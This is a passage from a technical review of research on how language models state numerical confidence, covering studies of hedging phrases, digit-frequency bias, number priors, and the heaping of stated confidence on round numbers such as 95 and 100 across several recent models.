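Zhou and colleagues tested whether models respond to such language by giving GPT-3 a question followed by the start of an answer, such as "What is the capital of Belarus? I'm 90% sure it's", and letting it continue. They used seven phrasings, each with 0%, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%, on 50 questions from each of four quiz collections.

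GPT-3 correctly answered only 57% of the questions from TriviaQA, one of the four collections, when the prompt included "I'm 90% sure it's". The expected calibration error, which here measures the gap between the percentage in the prompt and the accuracy of the answers, was between 0.30 and 0.50.

These errors sound terrible, but a model that simply ignored the percentages would do about equally badly. If its accuracy was $a$ at all seven levels, its error would be

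$$\text{ECE}(a) = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{c}|a-c|, \qquad c \in \{0,\ 0.1,\ 0.3,\ 0.5,\ 0.7,\ 0.9,\ 1\}$$

The error is 0.31 for a model that is right half the time and rises to 0.50 for one that is always right or always wrong. A low error would not be desirable, since the model would have to give wrong answers after "I'm 0% sure it's" even when it could answer correctly.

GPT-3 was usually most accurate with percentages between 70% and 90%, and less accurate with 100%. In 21 of 28 comparisons (seven phrasings on each of four collections), it gave the right answer a lower probability after "100%" than after "90%". If the two percentages worked equally well, 90% would do better in 21 or more comparisons by chance about six times in 1,000. The evidence is weaker than this suggests because the seven phrasings shared the same questions, so the comparisons are not independent.

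Zhou and colleagues attributed the drop to how people write "100%", often with a negation and seldom to claim certainty. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing a model's training data. GPT-3 is also older than the Pile, so the Pile can only serve as a proxy for the text GPT-3 was trained on.

Some of their other results make a general "100% effect" less likely. In a larger experiment, they tried 50 phrases, mostly without numbers, on six models. Across all the models and question collections, "I am 100% sure it's" was among the ten phrases with the highest accuracy. Accuracy was higher with hedges than with phrases of certainty, by about 8 percentage points for the largest GPT-3 model and 3 for GPT-4. For GPT-3 on TriviaQA, a phrase's predictability had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03), so the rarity of some phrases does not explain the differences in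 accuracy between them.

A newer experiment did not find that 100% was especially harmful. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) gave models sentences such as "I'm 75% confident that Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", each with several possible endings, and counted the most probable full sentence as the model's answer. They compared accuracy with and without the confidence phrase in 35 model versions, from GPT-2 to Qwen3.5.

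| Percentage in the sentence | Average change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0% | −5.6 |
| 25% | −5.4 |
| 50% | −4.6 |
| 75% | −3.9 |
| 100% | −3.6 |

Every percentage lowered average accuracy, but 100% did the least harm. It was worse than 75% in only 12 of the 35 versions. The word "certainly" also did less harm than "possibly", though the earlier results would suggest the opposite. This was not a direct repetition, because Kissling and colleagues did not test 90% and their models chose from a list, while GPT-3 answered freely. But the drop at 100% in 2023 was probably specific to GPT-3 or to the way Zhou and colleagues asked their questions. Kissling and colleagues suggest that models may interpret numerical phrases of doubt unreliably because they are rare in training text.

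Both experiments test the effect of percentages that a model reads before it answers, whereas a model stating its confidence chooses the number itself, after the answer. A model could give worse answers after reading "100%" and still write 100% too often, or give better answers after reading it and still write it too rarely.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a small experiment that came closer to measuring stated confidence, though it used phrases rather than numbers. They showed GPT-3 about 50 worked examples in which a phrase of certainty followed an answer whenever the model had given the correct answer a probability above 0.5. On 100 new questions, GPT-3 was right about 80% of the time when it added such a phrase and 79% when it did not. Its phrases matched its accuracy better when the examples had hedges after the low-probability answers. It was then right 74% of the time with a hedge and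 83% without. Because the examples taught GPT-3 when to use the phrases, we can learn little from this experiment about how it would use them without examples.

### Comparing corpora with models' answers

Ulmer and colleagues put questions from a range of academic subjects to six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and asked them to express their confidence in a natural way. They then checked whether the percentages common in the models' answers were also common in the news, in scientific papers, on Reddit and in books.

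They measured the match with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. It takes every pair of items and asks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. Tau was between 0.33 and 0.53 for phrases such as "probably" and "certainly", and between 0.06 and 0.47 for percentages. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.47 means about 74% of pairs were in the same order, and a tau of 0.06 means 53%, which is hardly better than chance.

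Percentages that are more common in text tend to be more common in models' answers, but the relation is weak in some comparisons. A shared preference for multiples of five and ten could produce it even if the models have not copied how often people write any particular number. The corpora were also small, and about 79% of the whole-number percentages never appeared in the books. Ulmer and colleagues say they don't know whether the models' developers trained on any of these texts.

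They argue all the same that biases in training data cause the poor calibration of stated confidence, which their counts alone can't establish.

Developers fine-tune models on datasets of good example replies. In three of the four such datasets examined (Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat), expressions of certainty outnumbered expressions of doubt, but in Tülu 3 they did not. Ambiguous expressions such as "can" outnumbered both in every dataset except Aya. These counts are at best a rough guide to how confident the examples sound, because the list of certainty markers includes "will", "fact" and "principle", so a sentence about a principle of physics counts as confident.

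In a separate experiment, the way models expressed confidence depended on the setting, and not only on how likely their answers were to be right. Ulmer and colleagues asked the six models the same 250 trivia questions while having them play various roles, such as an employee who wants to impress a boss or a citizen at an audience with a monarch. In a neutral setting, most models expressed confidence in either numbers or phrases, or not at all. When speaking to the monarch, they nearly always expressed some degree of confidence and often used both numbers and phrases. Their calibration also differed greatly between roles. The models may have been imitating how people talk in such situations, or just following instructions to make a good impression.

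### A bias towards small digits

In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) studied bias in the digits that models write, a simpler numerical pattern unrelated to idioms. They compared those digits with digit frequencies in a training corpus, then looked for the source of the bias inside the models.

Benford's law describes the first digits of numbers in many kinds of data, such as populations and financial records. It gives the share of numbers that begin with the digit $d$:

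$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

About 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Shao and colleagues found that the digits in OLMo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte corpus for training the open OLMo models, closely followed this pattern.

The test of whether models have the same preference used seven kinds of arithmetic problem, with more than 1,000 problems of each kind. Every digit from 0 to 9 was equally common in the correct answers, so a model without a preference should write each digit about 10% of the time. The digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits Mistral 7B wrote, and the model wrote far too few 8s and 9s. The other models also wrote too many small digits.

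The bias was stronger in mistakes. Shao and colleagues found that the first incorrect digits in Mistral's wrong answers closely followed Benford's law. This suggests that a model tends to produce common digits when it hasn't worked out the right one. A number prior could affect stated confidence in the same way, with the model giving a familiar number when it has little information about whether its answer is right.

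Shao and colleagues then traced the preference through the network using the logit lens, which turns the activations at a middle layer into next-token scores as if that layer were the last. Small digits gained most of their advantage in the final layers. In one comparison, the digits 1, 3 and 6 had about equal probabilities at certain layers, after which the probability of 1 rose faster than the other two.

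Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. In the late layers, the preference for certain digits followed the output of the feed-forward part much more closely. Shao and colleagues therefore examined the individual neurons there, each of which raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. They ranked the whole vocabulary by how strongly a neuron promotes each token and gave the digit $i$ the score

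$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{\text{sum of the ranks of all ten digits}}{\text{rank of } i}$$

If the ten ranks add up to 1,000 and the digit 1 is in tenth place, its score is 100. Each digit's total score across the neurons had a correlation of 0.949 with its frequency in the corpus.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because it rests on ten digits, and any two lists that both fall steadily from small digits to large ones will correlate strongly. The neurons the paper shows in detail also come from Llama 2, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral, whose developers used their own training data.

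Switching neurons off gives better evidence that they matter. Shao and colleagues disabled the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, and only while the model was writing digits. On one task, the share of 1s in Llama 2's output fell from 16.3% to 11.2%. But accuracy changed by only −1.4 to +1.3 percentage points across four models and four tasks. On linear equations, the change corrected 5.05% of Qwen2.5's answers but raised its accuracy by only 0.68 points, so it must have made about 4.4% of them wrong that had been right.

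The experiment shows that these neurons help to produce the extra 1s, but not that the corpus caused them to do so. Shao and colleagues say they do not claim a causal link between the training text and the bias, since showing one would require changing the text during training. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards.

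The digit study bears on stated confidence only by supporting the general idea that models can pick up the frequency of numbers in text and reproduce it where it doesn't belong. The bias it found, toward small first digits, is the opposite of the one in stated confidence. A model that chose a two-digit confidence by Benford's law would begin with 1 about 30% of the time and with 9 less than 5% of the time, while real models often write 90 and 95. Many models also treat "95" as one token, so a preference between single digits need not affect it. Shao and colleagues had to leave OLMo and Llama 3.1 out of their analysis of wrong digits because these models combine digits into single tokens.

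*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) reports that the probabilities models assign depend heavily on how common the numbers in a problem are, and on word choice and word order.

But not every pattern in the text turns up in a model's output. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability that models assign to each whole number when asked for a random one, in ranges up to 1–100. If models reproduced the most common numbers in their training text, they would pick multiples of ten too often. Before instruction tuning, a form of post-training, the models picked multiples of ten 0.92 to 1.12 times as often as they would if every number were equally likely (excluding the ends of the range). After instruction tuning, they almost never picked them.

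The untuned models also chose the two ends of the range only 0.30 to 0.60 times as often as the average number in between. So when the range was 1 to 100, they chose 100 too rarely, even though "100%" is one of the most common percentages in the Pile. The numbers a model prefers depend on what the prompt asks for, so how often a percentage appears in training text is a poor guide to how often a model will state it as its confidence.

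## How a frequent phrase could shift a stated number

A model might have a sound internal estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, but also tend to write some numbers more often than others. The number it states would then depend on both. A simple formula can illustrate the effect, though no one has shown that networks compute their confidence this way.

### A number prior multiplied by support

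After "Confidence:", a model assigns a probability to every number that could come next. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training models to state their confidence, works directly with the probabilities of the tokens 0 to 100. Let $\pi(c)$ be the strength of the number prior for $c$, and let $s_q(c)$ be the support that the internal estimate gives to $c$ for question $q$. The simplified model is

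$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{\pi(c)\, s_q(c)}{\sum_{c'} \pi(c')\, s_q(c')}$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. Here is an invented example with three possible numbers.

| Number | Support | Prior | Support × prior | Probability of writing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.39 |
| 87 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 95 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.138 | 0.59 |

The internal estimate favours 87, but the model usually writes 95. The prior for 95 is 69 times the prior for 87, a logit difference of about 4.2. For 87 to be the more likely output, the internal estimate would have to support it more than 69 times as strongly as 95.

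Strong enough support for a number can still outweigh the prior. If 87 had a support of 0.985, with 0.010 for 80 and 0.005 for 95, the model would write 87 about 60% of the time. If all three numbers had equal support, the output would follow the prior, and the model would write 95 in 69% of runs. The prior should therefore matter most when the model has little information about whether its answer is right.

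Requests for an arbitrary number come close to this case of equal support, because every answer is equally valid. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, measured which numbers between 1 and 30 models prefer. Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 0.79, while Qwen3-8B split almost all its probability between 15 (0.53) and 17 (0.47). The text before the answer could change the preference, so $\pi$ is at best constant for one wording of the prompt.

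The formula also treats a number as a single choice, but some models write numbers digit by digit. In one case that Huang and Liu selected for close study, a model answered 15 instead of 17 when they changed a single activation just before the answer. The model wrote 1 first either way, and the activation was no longer being changed when the model chose the second digit. Part of the effect had carried over in the model's internal state, so a preference can extend over more than one token. Huang and Liu do not determine where in training such preferences arise.

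### Lost precision and systematic bias

In the example, the support-weighted average of the numbers is 86.5. If the program draws numbers at random according to the final probabilities, the average stated confidence is 89.0, which is 2.5 points higher. This systematic bias is small, but the model now almost never produces 87. If the program always takes the most probable number, it writes 95 every time, and the bias grows to 8.5 points.

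A prior can also greatly reduce precision while adding hardly any bias. If it were 0.495 for both 80 and 95 and still 0.01 for 87, the average would be 86.0, close to the original 86.5, but the model would write 87 only 2% of the time. Conversely, a prior that rose smoothly towards 100 would inflate confidence without favouring round numbers. An explanation of heaping therefore need not explain overconfidence, or vice versa.

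Suppose that on a second question the support is 0.20 for 80, 0.50 for 87 and 0.30 for 95. The model has more reason to be confident than on the first question, but with the original prior its most probable number is still 95. A user who sees one reply to each question can't tell which answer deserves more confidence. The probabilities of the three numbers do change, raising the average stated number from 89.0 to 91.5, so drawing many replies could recover some of the lost information.

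Comparing questions is also the only way to test the formula, because some combination of prior and support will fit any probabilities for a single question. If the prior stays the same across questions, it cancels out of the comparison. Between the two questions above, the odds of 95 against 80 rise by a factor of 2.25, the same factor as the odds in the support. Researchers with an independent measure of support, perhaps from a probe, could check whether real models behave this way.

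### Why the frequency of 50 matters

The number 50 is common in the Pile but not in models' answers, which contradicts the simplest theory, that the prior equals a number's overall frequency in training text. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also reports that models rarely state low confidence.

If the questions were easy, the internal estimate would give 50 almost no weight, and multiplying by a large prior would still leave it unlikely. This could defend the theory, but models also state high confidence where they should be unsure. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model rated its certainty on a numeric scale where 5 meant certain. In scenarios that called for uncertainty, it wrongly expressed certainty 80% of the time. The defence would work here only if the internal estimate was itself far too high.

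If frequency explains the numbers, it must be frequency in a particular context. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses a prior of this kind in a formal account of how models come to ignore evidence in a prompt. It counts how often a task appears in the training text together with a given cue, and divides by everything that appears with that cue. The same idea gives a prior for confidence numbers:

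$$\pi(c \mid k) = \frac{n(c,k)}{\sum_{c'} n(c',k)}$$

Here $n(c,k)$ is the number of times $c$ appears in context $k$. Suppose a corpus contains "50%" 1,000 times and "95%" 600 times, but only 10 uses of "50%" and 60 uses of "95%" are in sentences like "I'm 95% sure". Then "50%" is more common overall, but "95%" is six times as common where people express confidence. These counts are invented, and the real ones are unknown.

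Even if the phrase counts fit the theory, they would not fully explain how the idiom shifts a stated number. A model writes from left to right, so in "I'm 95% sure" it produces the number before "sure". A confidence prompt often ends with "Confidence:" and contains no part of the idiom. For the idiom to affect the answer, the network must have learned to treat the two contexts as similar. It may instead have learned from text in which a number follows "Confidence:", such as the output of image-recognition software, in which case frequency would affect the stated number without any stock phrase.

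### Earlier evidence that common answers win

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found the same kind of competition between evidence and familiarity in text classification, before researchers looked for it in stated confidence. GPT-3 sorted texts that were spread evenly over 14 topics, but it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to choose topics whose names were more common on the web, with a correlation of 0.67. With only 14 names, that correlation is suggestive rather than conclusive.

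"Calibrate Before Use" measured a model's preference for particular labels by replacing the text to be classified with a content-free input, such as "N/A". In one prompt for judging whether a film review was positive or negative, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, though the input supported neither label. The paper corrected for this by dividing each label's probability by its probability for content-free inputs. With the 61.8% baseline, a review that scored 60% positive would count as negative, because 0.60/0.618 is smaller than 0.40/0.382. The correction improved average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

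In the formula above, this divides out $\pi$ and leaves only the support. The method doesn't apply as directly to confidence, because an empty review should be equally likely to get either label, but there is no reason to expect every number from 0 to 100 to be equally likely after an empty question. If a model is asked how sure it is of its answer to "N/A", 0 would be a reasonable response.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, studied answers that mean the same thing but differ in how common they are. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gives "U.S. of A." a lower one. The different names for the right answer compete for probability, and the rare one gets little. Confidence numbers could compete similarly. A model whose estimate is in the high eighties might spread its probability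 over 86, 87 and 88, so that each is less probable than 90 even if their combined probability is higher.

Their remedy was to divide the probability of an answer $y$ after the full question $x$ by its probability after a short ending that suits the task, such as "the answer is:":

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

They needed the ending because estimates of an answer's probability without any context "vary wildly". That is another reason to measure a number prior after a request for confidence rather than from counts over a whole corpus. The division had mixed results. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on the science questions in OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0% but lowered it on those in ARC-Easy from 73.5% to 63.3%.

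Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, showed that this competition often can't change a model's answer. Suppose the two leading answers on a list have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35. Wordings not on the list then share at most 0.10, too little to lift the second answer above the first. When the prompt listed the choices and gave two worked examples, unlisted wordings could have affected at most 5% of instruction-tuned models' answers. For models that benefited from seeing the choices, dividing out the prior generally lowered accuracy.

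A confidence prompt that gives a scale also lists its permitted answers, so competition between "87" and "eighty-seven" probably matters little. But 86, 87 and 88 are all permitted and can still compete. Wiegreffe and colleagues also note that the division penalises any answer that the model rates as correct for many questions. A model that is usually right should write 95 often, and dividing out that preference would discard real information.

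McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, provide the closest parallel to the proposed mechanism. They argue that training on next-word prediction should make models favour probable outputs even on tasks with one definite answer. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output})$$

where the last factor plays the part of the number prior. They say explicitly that a model need not compute the two factors separately for its behaviour to look this way.

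In one test by McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 counted lists of 1 to 100 items and was more accurate when the correct count was a common number. In one example it answered 30 both when there were 30 letters and when there were 29. When it counted words, its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with how common the number was on the web and 0.70 with the size of the number. To separate the effects of frequency and size, the researchers compared numbers at least twice as common as a close neighbour with the numbers on either side. Accuracy was still much higher for the common numbers. But many common numbers are round, so a model that rounded a rough count would produce much the same pattern.

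Cipher experiments with GPT-4 are the best precedent for a whole stock phrase replacing the right answer. GPT-4 had to decode sentences in which each letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. When the shift was ten places, which is unusual, it sometimes wrote a famous line instead, such as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. It produced familiar text when its estimate of the right answer was weak. If stock phrases affect stated confidence in the same way, they should do so mainly on questions where the model's internal estimate is vague.

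Training a model to reason step by step reduces its bias toward probable text but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that OpenAI's o1 decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answer was highly probable text and 47% when it was least probable.

### Five explanations and their predictions

These precedents make it plausible that familiar text could shift a stated number, but they don't show whether familiarity is the cause or, if it is, which kind. There are at least five possible explanations for why models state numbers such as 95 and 100.

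Under the strict form of the stock-phrase theory, a model repeats a whole phrase, which would add 50s, 99s and 100s but not 90s or 95s. Asking "How sure are you?" should also produce more 99s than asking "What is the probability that your answer is correct?", because it is closer to the idiom "99% sure".

Alternatively, models may favour a number simply because it is common in text, in idioms or elsewhere. They should then favour the same numbers in unrelated tasks. Results from random-number requests are evidence against this explanation. In Ansari's experiments, instruction tuning raised the probability of 17 in 10 of 15 models and lowered it in the other five. Gemma 3 4B went from no preference for 17 to choosing it almost every time in the range 1 to 30, while Qwen3-1.7B switched from 17 to 15. If these preferences came only from how often numbers appear in text, tuning should not change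 them so much, or in such different directions.

A third possibility is honest rounding. As Ulmer and colleagues explain, people usually accept 52 being reported as 50, but reporting 50 as 52 can seem misleading because it implies precision. If the model in the worked example rounded to the nearest five, 87 would become 85, and the other two numbers would stay the same. It would usually write 85, and the average would be 85.5. Rounding can therefore explain the missing 87 but not the jump to 95.

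Training may also have rewarded answers that sound sure. This would raise confidence throughout, and the effect should be stronger after post-training than before. It wouldn't explain why a model prefers 95 to 96, so the heaping would also require rounding or frequency. The reward should also make answers in words more confident, but in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, the model that wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases on the numeric scale did so in only 14% when it answered in words. A general reward for confidence doesn't easily explain that difference. Neither does a stock phrase, because "five sure" isn't a phrase people use.

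*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) also found that calibration generally worsened when models wrote a probability such as 0.95 directly instead of choosing from preset ranges. A number prior could explain this, but a short list of options may also be easier to use well.

Finally, the number could come from the prompt. A request for confidence "from 0 to 100" contains the number 100, and a sample reply may contain another. Models are prone to this effect, called anchoring. In a test of factual knowledge with four worked examples, Zhao and colleagues found that half of GPT-3's answers repeated one of the example answers, about twice as many as should have. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues found that after instructions about ciphers, GPT-4 decoded "decision" as "decryption", a much rarer word overall but one that fits the prompt.

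Changing the scale, number format and language would help distinguish these explanations. Each row of the table assumes a confident model to which only one explanation applies.

| Explanation | Scale from 0 to 73 | Numbers spelled as words | Language with different idioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole phrase intrudes | Less heaping, or replies such as 99 that are off the scale | More "ninety-nine", if people usually spell out the idiom | Favourites follow the local idioms |
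| The number is common in text | Common numbers, such as 50 and 70 | Favourites follow how common each number word is | Favourites follow how common each number is in that language |
| Honest rounding | Nearest round number, such as 70 for 95% confidence | No change | No change where people round the same way |
| Reward for sounding sure | High numbers, round or not | High numbers, and strong words such as "certain" | High numbers wherever the training carries over |
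| Anchoring on the prompt | 73, or a number from an example | Weaker effect if the prompt uses digits | No change if the scale and examples stay the same |

The scale from 0 to 73 is useful because 95% of the way up is about 69, a number with no stock phrase. Dai and Wang (2026) found in *Beyond 0–100* (also circulated as *Rescaling confidence*) that round numbers remained common on this scale, so models can favour them without a stock phrase. Rounding and how common the numbers are fit this result better than a strict version of the stock-phrase theory does.

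Changing the scale can give misleading results when the prompt contains numbers. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found that smaller scales made models much less likely to reply with a number from the prompt, but their errors on probability problems grew. Jhang does not settle whether the models copied less or the smaller scale made it harder to give the copied number.

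Chinese would be a good choice for the language test. One of its common expressions for "very likely", *shí yǒu bā jiǔ*, literally means "eight or nine out of ten". If whole phrases influence the stated number, models should state more confidences between 80 and 90 in Chinese than in English, and fewer 99s. The comparison would have to use questions on which the model is equally accurate in both languages, because a model that is less accurate in Chinese should be less confident there. It would also need a count of ordinary percentages in Chinese text, to rule out the possibility that 80 and 90 are more common in that language generally.

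## Which numbers models report

Dai and Wang, who also devised the scale from 0 to 73, made the most detailed count of the confidence numbers that models write. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of Meta's Llama 4 models and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on questions from three public datasets: 1,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (MMLU), 1,319 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 817 multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

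Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence as a whole number from 0, "no confidence at all", to 100, "absolute certainty". The program always chose the most probable next token. In a pilot without the whole-number instruction, about 8% of the replies contained decimals or ranges such as 85–90.

### Three numbers cover most answers

On the standard scale, three numbers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of each model's replies. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

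| Model | Most common number | Its share of replies | Share of the top three numbers | Accuracy at the most common number | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 85% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 79% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 79% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 76% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 83% | 79% |
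| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 71% | 68% |

Gemini reported a confidence of 100 for about two answers in three, and 21% of those answers were wrong. Its accuracy at 100 was only one percentage point above its overall accuracy, so a user who saw a 100 learned almost nothing about whether to trust that answer.

A number prior should produce the same favourites on easy and hard questions, and each model did have the same most common number on all three datasets. Gemini's accuracy fell from 82% on MMLU to 75% on GSM8K and 70% on TruthfulQA, but its share of 100s rose slightly, from 66.1% to 69.2% and 69.8%. Qwen3-30B showed the same pattern. If the models' confidence had followed their accuracy, 100 should have become rarer, since it is the top of the scale. Either the models have a habit of writing 100, or their internal estimates did not fall as the questions became harder.

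Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. If most of Gemini's right and wrong answers tie at 100, its AUROC can't be much above 0.65 on any of the three datasets, but the paper reports an average of 0.79. GPT-5.2 also solved only 78% of the mathematics problems, although the prompt asked it to work step by step. GPT-4, a much older model, solved 93.6% of the school mathematics problems in tests by Xiong and colleagues. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than they look, which makes it important that other researchers have found the same heaping.

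### The same heaping in other tests

In the Amazon study *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had models sort texts into categories and state their confidence. In 872 judgments of whether a film review was positive or negative, Qwen3-32B used only eight numbers: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. More than half of its replies were 95. It used at most 12 different numbers on any of the four datasets, one of which had 8,604 items.

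On average, the five most common numbers made up 92% of Qwen3-32B's replies and 96% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. When the models reasoned before answering, the shares were still 89% and 90%.

Qwen3-32B never wrote 50, 99 or 100 for the film reviews, although stock phrases should produce these numbers. With only two possible labels, a model that couldn't tell whether a review was positive might be expected to fall back on "fifty-fifty". This result comes from one model on one dataset.

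Merdjanovska and colleagues also tried a scale from 0 to 9. On that scale, Qwen3-32B used seven numbers for the film reviews, mostly 8 and 9. Neither is a round number, so part of the heaping comes from models placing most of their answers near the top of whatever scale they are given.

Heaping limits the choice of cut-offs for anyone who wants to discard a model's least confident answers. With Qwen3-32B's stated numbers, discarding 23.6% of the film reviews left answers that were 97.9% accurate. The next possible cut-off discarded 39.7% and raised accuracy to 98.7%. Someone who needed 98% accuracy would therefore have to discard another 16.1% of the reviews.

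To get finer values, Merdjanovska and colleagues used the probabilities of all ten digits at each position instead of only the digits that the model wrote. If $P(x_1=d)$ and $P(x_2=d)$ are the probabilities of the digit $d$ in the tens and units places, the confidence is

$$\text{confidence} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(x_1=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(x_2=d)$$

Suppose a model writes 95. For the first digit, it gave 9 a probability of 0.8 and 8 a probability of 0.2. For the second, it gave 5 a probability of 0.9 and 0 a probability of 0.1. The formula gives 88 + 4.5 = 92.5. This is an approximation because the formula treats the two digits as independent, but the model's probabilities for the second digit depend on the first.

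Using the digit probabilities gave Qwen3-32B 630 different confidence values on the film reviews instead of eight, and reaching 98% accuracy required discarding only 28.1% of the reviews. Across the four datasets, however, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and the model remained about as overconfident as before; its expected calibration error went from 0.235 to 0.234.

Heaping can also distort comparisons between methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five methods by plotting accuracy against the share of answers discarded and measuring the area under the curve. Agreement among four samples ranked best when they joined the points with straight lines, as many earlier studies had, but worst when they drew steps. Steps are correct for values with gaps, because no cut-offs exist between the points. Four samples can produce only a few levels of agreement, so this measure heaps too, even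 though it involves no number words.

The calibration error has a similar weakness because it depends on how one groups the answers. From the same GPT-5.2 replies on MMLU, Dai and Wang got an ECE of 0.082 with bins of equal width and 0.051 with bins holding equal numbers of answers.

Models also prefer round numbers when the percentages don't express confidence. *One Size Fits None* (2026) examined how models advise people to divide their money among investments. Without web search, 89% to 100% of the percentages were multiples of five, compared with the 20% expected by chance. In the GPT-5.4 family, web search reduced the share from 89–97% to 63–69%. Round allocations are reasonable advice, since few investors need exactly 23% of their portfolio in bonds, but phrases about being sure are unlikely to explain them.

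The preference for round numbers depends on the task. Models favour them where people would normally round, as in estimates and shares, but when Ansari asked for a random number, instruction-tuned models almost never chose a multiple of ten.

### Scales with unusual limits

If the number a model reports most often stood for a fixed degree of confidence, it would change with the scale. Dai and Wang tried five scales with unusual limits and counted how many replies were multiples of five. The chance figures assume that every whole number on the scale is equally likely.

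| Scale | Multiples of five on the scale | Share expected by chance | Share of replies, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 21 of 101 | 20.8% | 88.7–96.5% |
| 0–97 | 20 of 98 | 20.4% | 85.3–93.8% |
| 0–73 | 15 of 74 | 20.3% | 71.2–82.6% |
| 14–86 | 15 of 73 | 20.5% | 68.5–80.1% |
| 7–79 | 14 of 73 | 19.2% | 69.8–81.2% |
| 3–38 | 7 of 36 | 19.4% | 58.3–68.4% |

Chance is a rough standard, because a confident model wouldn't spread its replies over a whole scale. But even if a model picked at random from the whole numbers between 90 and 100, only 27% of its replies would be multiples of five. The unusual limits weakened the preference for multiples of five but didn't remove it. On every scale, their share was at least three times what chance would give.

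The scale from 0 to 97 gives the clearest evidence about what Gemini's 100s meant. Its prompt defined 97, instead of 100, as absolute certainty. Gemini had reported 100 for 68.4% of its answers on the standard scale, but on this scale 93.8% of its replies were multiples of five, so at most 6.2% can have been 97. Most of its 100s therefore can't have expressed absolute certainty.

This is also evidence against models copying the highest number in the prompt, since they would then have written 97. It doesn't show whether they round or prefer common numbers. A model that was 98% sure and rounded to the nearest five would write 100 on the standard scale and 95 on this one, and a model that favoured common numbers might do the same.

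On the scale from 3 to 38, the models often gave numbers outside the limits. The share of replies that missed the scale by more than 5% of its width ranged from 8.6% (GPT-5.2) to 21.2% (Qwen3-30B). If whole stock phrases were intruding, they would probably produce replies such as 99. But a 40 would also count as a miss, and so would a 95 carried over from the standard scale. Dai and Wang report only how many replies were off the scale. A list of the numbers would be an easy test of the stock-phrase theory.

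The preference for multiples of five persists when tokens are drawn at random according to their probabilities. Dai and Wang found that 88.1% of GPT-5.2's replies on MMLU were multiples of five with this method, compared with 94.2% when they always took the most probable token.

### The probabilities behind the numbers

A written reply shows only which number the model chose. A model that writes 95 could have given 94 nearly the same probability, in which case its preference for 95 would be slight. To check this, Dai and Wang looked at the token probabilities of two models at the point where they write their confidence. Multiples of five accounted for 92.4% of the combined probability of the five most likely tokens in Llama 4 Maverick and 94.1% in Qwen3-235B. On a scale from 0 to 20, the shares were 67.3% and 69.8%.

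So the preference is strong, at least in Llama 4 Maverick. Qwen3 models write numbers one digit at a time, which is why the digit formula works for Qwen3-32B. But the Qwen figure is harder to interpret, because Dai and Wang do not explain how they combined the digits.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* found that the model overused the top rating, "5", and gave it most of the token probability even in scenarios that called for uncertainty.

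Dai and Wang consider their result consistent with the hypothesis that models prefer round numbers because those tokens are common in training text. As support, they report a correlation (0.93 and 0.91 for the two models) between the probability of multiples of five and how often the models wrote them. This correlation is not evidence about the cause, because a program that always takes the most probable token will write high-probability numbers regardless of what made them probable.

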